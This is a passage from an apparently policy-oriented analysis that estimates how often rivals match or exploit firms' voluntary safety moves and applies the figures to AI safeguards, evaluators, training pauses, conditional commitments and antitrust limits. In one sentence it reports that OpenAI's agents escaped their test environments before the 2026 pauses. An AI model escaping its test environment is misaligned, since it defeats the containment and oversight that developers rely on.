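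This contrast is probably exaggerated, because people look for a common cause when firms act together but rarely look for one when rivals don't respond. Some of the unanswered moves may have coincided with pressure that nobody wrote about. Removing every common-cause case also excludes too many if the first mover still influenced when or how its rivals acted, as IBM probably did. The share of moves that rivals would have ignored without outside pressure is therefore probably above 35 percent, but 56 percent is only a rough estimate.

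Under the stricter view, three partial matches count as unanswered, on the grounds that the police market is the relevant one for IBM, only an end to sales would answer Twitter, and Renault is not one of Volvo's main rivals. A more generous view would count BASF's plan as an answer to 3M's second exit, reducing the unanswered total to five. Reasonable people could therefore put the unanswered share of the same 17 moves anywhere from 29 to 53 percent.

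### Which mechanisms go with an answer

The AI and digital cases also fit the four mechanisms that explain the older ones, although some could go in more than one row.

| Main mechanism | Cases | Unanswered | Partly matched | Matched | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard (Baycol, Vioxx, ranitidine, GPT-2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Movable customers (both 3M exits, CVS, Maven, Twitter, IBM, DALL-E 2) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
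| Expected regulation (SC Johnson, DuPont, Lowe's, Anthropic's framework) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Costly feature (Ford's package, Volvo's speed cap) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Rivals were least likely to follow when the first mover left behind customers they could serve, and most likely to follow when they expected a law, which is consistent with their incentives. However, the intervals for the share of moves that went unanswered overlap, running from 25 to 84 percent for movable customers and from 0 to 49 percent for expected regulation.

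The split is also sensitive to single cases. 3M expected regulation when it announced its second exit, and moving that case to the expected-regulation row would give one unanswered move out of five there and three out of six under movable customers. The costly-feature row looks better than it should because it leaves out SawStop, the most expensive feature, which was not a safety move.

### The moves nobody recorded

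Selection bias is a more serious problem than the small sample. These cases are all moves that journalists, regulators or researchers wrote about, and people write about a safety move more often when something follows from it. IBM's exit became a story partly because Amazon and Microsoft acted within three days. If a medium-sized manufacturer adds a guard to its machines and no competitor does the same, the only record may be an old catalogue.

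Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, took three well-known studies in comparative politics that had chosen cases by their outcome and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed each time. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* makes a related point about business. Because failed organisations disappear, and books and the press concentrate on successful ones, people who learn from visible examples can come to believe false things about what works.

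The size of the bias depends on how much harder it is to find an unanswered move than an answered one. If the sample contains 6 unanswered and 11 answered moves, and an unanswered move is only r times as likely to leave a record, the corrected share is

(6/r) / (6/r + 11)

| Chance of a record, relative to answered moves | Missing unanswered moves | Corrected share unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 35% |
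| One half | 6 | 52% |
| One third | 12 | 62% |
| One quarter | 18 | 69% |
| One tenth | 54 | 85% |

Nobody has measured r. A value of one half seems quite plausible for large public companies, because they announce their withdrawals and reporters follow them. One tenth might be right for a small change inside a product. Twelve missing moves would be few for 70 years and half a dozen industries, but adding them would raise the unanswered share from about a third to well over half.

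Exploitation, by contrast, is probably overcounted, because cases where a rival takes abandoned customers are more likely to be reported. If no rival exploited the 12 missing moves, including them would lower the exploited share from 24 to 14 percent.

Some matched moves also leave no record. If one company quietly decides that a product is too dangerous to develop and its competitors agree, the product never appears and nobody has a reason to write about it. Adding six such matches to the 12 missing unanswered moves would bring the unanswered share back down to 51 percent. Unrecorded matches are probably rarer than unrecorded unanswered moves, because rivals usually have to learn of a decision before they can copy it, but they limit how far we should correct the figure upwards.

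*Insights and Pitfalls* notes that disputes about selection bias in qualitative research often get stuck on the appropriate frame of comparison. The right frame here would be a list of every voluntary safety measure that cost a firm something, but no such list exists. *Hiding in the Herd* could measure clusters of car recalls because a regulator logged every recall, including the obscure ones.

Car safety features might be the best place to build a proper sample. A researcher could list every feature that one manufacturer introduced before a law required it, including forgotten ones, and check whether its main rivals sold the same feature two years later. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) reports that crash avoidance systems started on a few luxury models, and that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most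 vehicles on the road. That delay doesn't directly measure how slowly rivals match each other, because old cars stay in use for many years after every manufacturer has adopted a feature. But it suggests that a two-year count of ordinary features would find fewer matches than a count of famous ones.

### What the catalogues of restraint add

Two existing catalogues cover the related question of when people hold back from a technology that would benefit them, but neither adds a case to the count.

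The research group AI Impacts looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of downsides that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

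- **Geoengineering:** researchers and campaigners have blocked the experiments that would have to come before anyone could cool the planet deliberately. AI Impacts values the forgone benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- **Nuclear power:** some countries have restricted or abandoned it, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
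- **Vaccine challenge trials:** researchers seldom infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine, although doing so might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

None of the three cases has a firm that moved first and rivals that could follow. Challenge trials come closest, because Pfizer or Moderna could have gained from running one, but ethics boards constrained every company at once, so no company moved first. The list also includes 11 plausible cases that the group has not investigated, such as airships and fracking. Of these, only CFCs overlap with the 17 moves, and the count already includes them twice.

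In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas gives many more examples, most of them state projects. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States gave up Project Westford, a scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications. Elsewhere, Maas said his full list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis. That list may include a few companies, but none of the cases in the essay is a safety move by a single firm.

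The catalogues have the same weakness as the 17 cases. AI Impacts finds examples by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, which favours famous ones. Both catalogues also list only cases of restraint. They can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because they leave out the cases where someone gave in to temptation.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms strongly influenced people to hold back, especially when regulation enforced those norms. This agrees with the finding that rivals followed most often when they expected a law. AI Impacts is most unsure whether any particular actor could have captured the technologies' benefits, and so whether anyone was really tempted to pursue them. The same doubt applies to safety moves that cost a firm little, such as IBM's exit from facial recognition.

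Maas may be right that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones nobody built. But a firm's rivals could just as easily have ignored a forgotten act of restraint as matched it, so his argument doesn't show whether 35 percent is too high or too low.

### Compared with ordinary business moves

Studies of ordinary competition are a useful check because researchers chose the data without knowing whether anyone had reacted. In the supermarket data used in *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks*, the chance that neither of two rivals matched a promotion was between 48 and 70 percent, depending on how similarly the rivals behaved. Incumbents in Bowman and Gatignon's study ignored about 40 percent of new products. By the same reasoning, the chance that two incumbents would both ignore a new product is between 16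 and 40 percent.

The share of safety moves that go unanswered, 35 percent, is below the supermarket range and within the range for new products. We would expect it to be higher than either, since a withdrawal takes no sales from rivals. It may be lower than expected partly because rivals had two years to respond, much longer than the weeks in which a supermarket brand reacts. But it would also be low if many unanswered moves were never recorded.

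Krieger's data on drug trials, which cover thousands of projects, including ones that no newspaper mentioned, support the same conclusion. Only about 5 to 16 percent of a failed drug's closest competitors stopped within six months. If a company had three such competitors and they decided independently, the chance that none of them stopped would be between 59 and 86 percent. That range is probably too high an estimate of how often safety moves go unanswered, because a trial failure is not a safety move and six months is a short time. The data still suggest that a more complete set of cases would contain many more rivals who carried on as before.

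### The estimate

Rivals probably leave between 35 and 70 percent of safety moves by large, well-known firms unanswered, and a value near half seems most likely. Confidence in this range is about 75 percent, which is a judgement rather than a calculated figure. The low end is the share of recorded moves that went unanswered. The high end is roughly what the share would be if unanswered moves were a quarter as likely as answered ones to be recorded, and it is also the top of the supermarket range.

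Full matches are less common, at perhaps 5 to 25 percent of moves, and most of them probably also need outside pressure. Rivals exploit perhaps 10 to 35 percent of moves. Both ranges are somewhat less certain because they rest on three and four cases, respectively.

These figures come from cases that people happened to document, not from a random sample of safety moves. They would be a poor guide to small firms or unannounced safeguards, where the unanswered share could easily exceed 70 percent. The four completed AI cases are also too few for a separate AI estimate. Leading AI companies rarely miss each other's public announcements, which is a reason to expect a figure in the lower half of the range. But they have not yet shown how they respond when a rival gives up something expensive for a long time.

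## What the estimate implies for unilateral AI safety measures

A company deciding whether to act alone needs to know what the measure achieves by itself and how rivals might add to the benefit or undo it. Let a be the harm the company avoids by changing its own conduct, b the further harm avoided if rivals match the move, and c the harm added if they exploit it. If m is the chance of a match and e the chance of exploitation, acting alone reduces expected harm when

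a + m × b > e × c

Suppose a safety move brings 2 units of benefit on its own and 6 more if a competitor matches it, but causes 5 units of harm if competitors exploit it. If exploitation is 80 percent likely, the expected harm is 4 units, so the move needs a better than one-in-three chance of being matched to do more good than harm on average. If exploitation is 30 percent likely, the expected harm is only 1.5 units, and the move does more good than harm on average even if nobody matches it.

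With these values, a company's safety move reduces expected harm even if no rival matches it, as long as exploitation is less than 40 percent likely. The estimate from past cases is 10 to 35 percent. If we take 20 percent for exploitation and 15 percent for a full match, the move avoids an expected 2 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.9 units of harm, almost as much as the 2 units it would avoid if rivals did not react.

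The example is also fairly pessimistic, because c is larger than a. If rivals only pick up the customers the careful company gives up, and their product is equally dangerous, c can't exceed a and the move can't raise expected harm. The race argument depends on rivals doing something worse than that, or on the careful company losing its influence.

The rule measures harm to everyone but not the company's profits, so a move can pass it and still cost more than the company can afford.

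### Safeguards, evaluators and pauses

Nobody has measured a, b and c for AI, so the values below are only illustrative. The last two columns show how likely a full match would have to be for the measure to reduce harm.

| Measure | a | b | c | Match needed if e = 35% | Match needed if e = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against misuse | 1 | 4 | 1 | None | None |
| Outside evaluators | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | None | None |
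| Six-week training pause | 1 | 4 | 2 | None | 15% |
| Six-month training pause | 2 | 6 | 10 | 25% | 100% |

A safeguard against biological misuse easily passes this test because the company keeps selling its model and loses few legitimate customers. But determined attackers can switch models, so most of the benefit b comes only when the last capable developer adds a safeguard. If only half the market matches the move, it may produce little of that benefit.

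Outside evaluators also cost little, so the main doubt is whether they achieve anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He compares Anthropic's plan to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as their neighbours at Anthropic will eventually apply for jobs there.

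If Karpf is right, a is close to zero for evaluators, and it could be negative if their presence reassures a government that would otherwise have stepped in. His objection is strongest on enforcement, since evaluators can't stop a launch. But they can give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. METR, for example, has said publicly that Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

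The value of a pause depends on what the company does with the time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. A six-week pause would reduce the risk much less.

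The table is too kind to the six-month pause. The historical rate of exploitation counts only rivals that expand or speed up, but a rival can overtake a company that stops for six months simply by carrying on. If harm c occurs whenever rivals fail to match the pause, the condition becomes

a + m × b > (1 − m) × c

With the values in the table, a match would have to be more than 50 percent likely to justify a long pause by one company. Even if c were only 5, it would have to be more than 27 percent likely, just above the 5 to 25 percent estimated from past moves. Such a pause therefore looks hard to justify on these numbers, unless the company can restart before it loses its position, as Irving proposes.

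The answer changes if the company's own work is the main danger. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments before its two pauses in 2026, so a may have been much larger than 2. If a is at least as large as c, stopping reduces harm whatever rivals do, so the race argument is a poor reason to continue a training run that has already gone wrong.

### Whether the past rates apply to AI

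The historical cases come mostly from industries that differ from AI in several ways, such as having more main rivals. If each of five rivals had a 30 percent chance of following and they decided independently, the chance that none followed would be 17 percent. With two rivals, it would be 49 percent. A rival's exit is also worth more when fewer companies remain, as Krieger found in drug development.

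AI products change much faster than cars or chemicals. At the pace of OpenAI's recent Astra releases, a competitor could release nine more versions within the two-year window. A response after 18 months would count as a match but might come too late to prevent much harm. For AI, m should therefore be the chance of a match within a few months. Rivals have sometimes been that quick, as when OpenAI and Google added biological safeguards within three months of Anthropic doing so.

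Investors also expect enormous rewards from leading in AI. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), Martin writes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September 2026 to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. He thinks each company sees a prisoner's dilemma and wants assurance that if it slowed down, the other would not take advantage. Few of the firms in the historical cases had so much to lose by falling behind.

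Other differences make competitors more likely to respond. AI companies announce their moves, and the leaders of Anthropic's main rivals replied to Amodei's September essay within hours. Researchers can leave for a competitor whose practices they prefer, although the evidence that this changes companies' behaviour comes mainly from Amodei himself.

Expected regulation should also help. In all four completed cases where it was the main mechanism, at least one main rival followed. But the rules that governments have adopted or considered so far mostly concern safeguards, reporting and audits. The Trump administration has said that the United States will not pause, so companies have little reason to stop training in anticipation of a law requiring them to stop.

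The past rates are a reasonable guide to how often competitors will match visible, inexpensive measures, though they may understate it. They are a poor guide for long pauses, because AI companies have never faced a six-month pause by a rival. For a pause of that length, a chance of a full match below 10 percent seems more realistic than the 15 percent used in the example.

### How far the lead over China limits a slowdown

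According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed further, those projects could pull ahead, and Amodei expects them to take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he writes, China would be able "to militarily dominate democracies".

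Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese progress stays at a constant speed. If the Americans slow by a quarter, they give up three months of progress each year and lose their lead in two years. If they slow by half, they lose it in one. Anthropic argues that democracies also have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. That could make the lead last longer. Chinese progress might also slow somewhat if China's developers rely on copying American advances.

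Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as a better model, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a conflict. He cites an FP Analytics report that says Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

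Bauschard is less persuasive when he accuses Amodei of assuming that China's AI would stay under control. In the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and raises military domination as the danger if they keep it. But Bauschard is right that Amodei should specify a capability and a length of time, because "a lead" is too vague on its own.

Some critics want broader cooperation. The Toda Peace Institute had already argued that rules for frontier AI must also cover countries outside a democratic coalition. It wants the United Nations to start developing verification methods, drawing on arms control, that can work between rivals who don't trust each other. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, instead objects to the slowdown itself.

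Competition with China is a stronger argument against a slowdown by the whole American industry than against a pause by one company. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, the American lead shrinks only by however far Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, and not at all if OpenAI was already ahead. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company that cites China as a reason not to pause alone has to explain why its domestic rivals could not maintain the lead.

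### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect only if rivals do something specified. It is meant to reduce the cost of moving alone. Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out three:

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
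| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | To meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to reach that standard, but not necessarily to delay |

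Each promise applies where the decision rule is easiest to satisfy. A company with a clear lead can slow down without losing it, so c is small. If every competitor has already contained the risk, m is effectively 1. In the last scenario, the safeguard is affordable and a competitor has shown it is possible.

The first two promises depend on a high threshold. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if models' effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold to qualify.

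These scenarios leave out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

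A condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 works in the opposite direction, in that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

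The clause makes OpenAI's promise more believable, because few people would expect a company to keep an expensive safeguard forever while its competitors ignored the risk. But it gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else. If several companies had such clauses, one company's weak safeguards could lead a second to relax its rules, and a third might then cite both. The requirement to stay more protective slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

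### When everyone waits for proof

Suppose three companies each promise to pause once they have proof that the other two have paused. No company can supply that proof without pausing first, so all three keep training without breaking their promises. They would also be keeping their promises if all three paused, but this arrangement gives them no way to reach that outcome.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors has a similar weakness, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If there were five competitors, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five did would be 59 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

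Companies could avoid the deadlock by signing an agreement that takes effect once everyone has signed. One company could also pause reversibly, as Irving proposes, which would give its competitors something to respond to, though they might wait to see whether it restarts.

Verification can make a rival's announced pause more credible. In the earlier assurance game, a company should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too. Suppose it starts at 50 percent, and the rival then announces a pause. If 90 percent of companies that pause would make this announcement, but so would 60 percent of those that secretly continue, the probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, so the company should keep racing. If independent evaluators would confirm 90 percent of real pauses and mistakenly confirm only 10 percent of false ones, their confirmation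 alone would raise the probability from 50 percent to 90 percent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone isn't enough, but verification can help if the companies also make their pauses conditional on each other's. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier table apply every month for a year. A company that keeps its promise gets 3 × 12 = 36. If it cheats and its rival finds out after d months and resumes training, it gets

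4d + 2 × (12 − d) = 24 + 2d

A company benefits from cheating only if the cheating takes more than six months to discover. Embedded evaluators would probably notice a large training run much sooner. The calculation assumes that a cheater can't gain a permanent lead before being caught, which is less certain in AI than in most industries.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. In late 2026, the evaluators at OpenAI could not yet do this well because their access was too narrow. Evaluators would also need to report quickly, since OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training in October.

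### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits how far companies can coordinate. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

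The complaint also cites a petition from the summer in which employees said that companies faced pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs treat it as an early sign of coordination, but it could equally suggest that companies were unwilling to slow down because they had no agreement with each other. US law doesn't forbid rivals from acting alike, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do so.

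The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So even on their view of the law, a company could on its own add a safeguard, admit evaluators or pause training.

Conditional commitments carry more antitrust risk than unconditional ones. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which sold newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had told investors on a public call that it would stop cutting prices if the rival did the same. A promise to pause AI development if competitors pause has a similar form but a very different purpose. A promise to match a competitor's safeguards seems safer than a promise to match its delays,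 because matching safeguards does not directly restrict what customers can buy.

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said safety work doesn't have to wait for a waiver. They could both be right, since sharing research on safeguards carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing to limit the pace of AI development. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

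The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the combination would protect established companies from challengers. The administration later called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of large technology companies were also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

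The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views from November on whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

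Another expert warned against asking regulators to balance lost competition against safety. The expert doubted that the agencies had the expertise, and thought that the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* might forbid such balancing. In that case, engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the defence. An agreement to slow AI because competition makes it dangerous would face much the same objection.

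Antitrust guidance could come fairly soon. The Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A letter from the agencies approving a specific plan, such as a common standard for evaluators, would let companies verify each other's safeguards without an antitrust exemption. The agencies would be much less likely to approve a shared limit on the pace of development, which may need a law.
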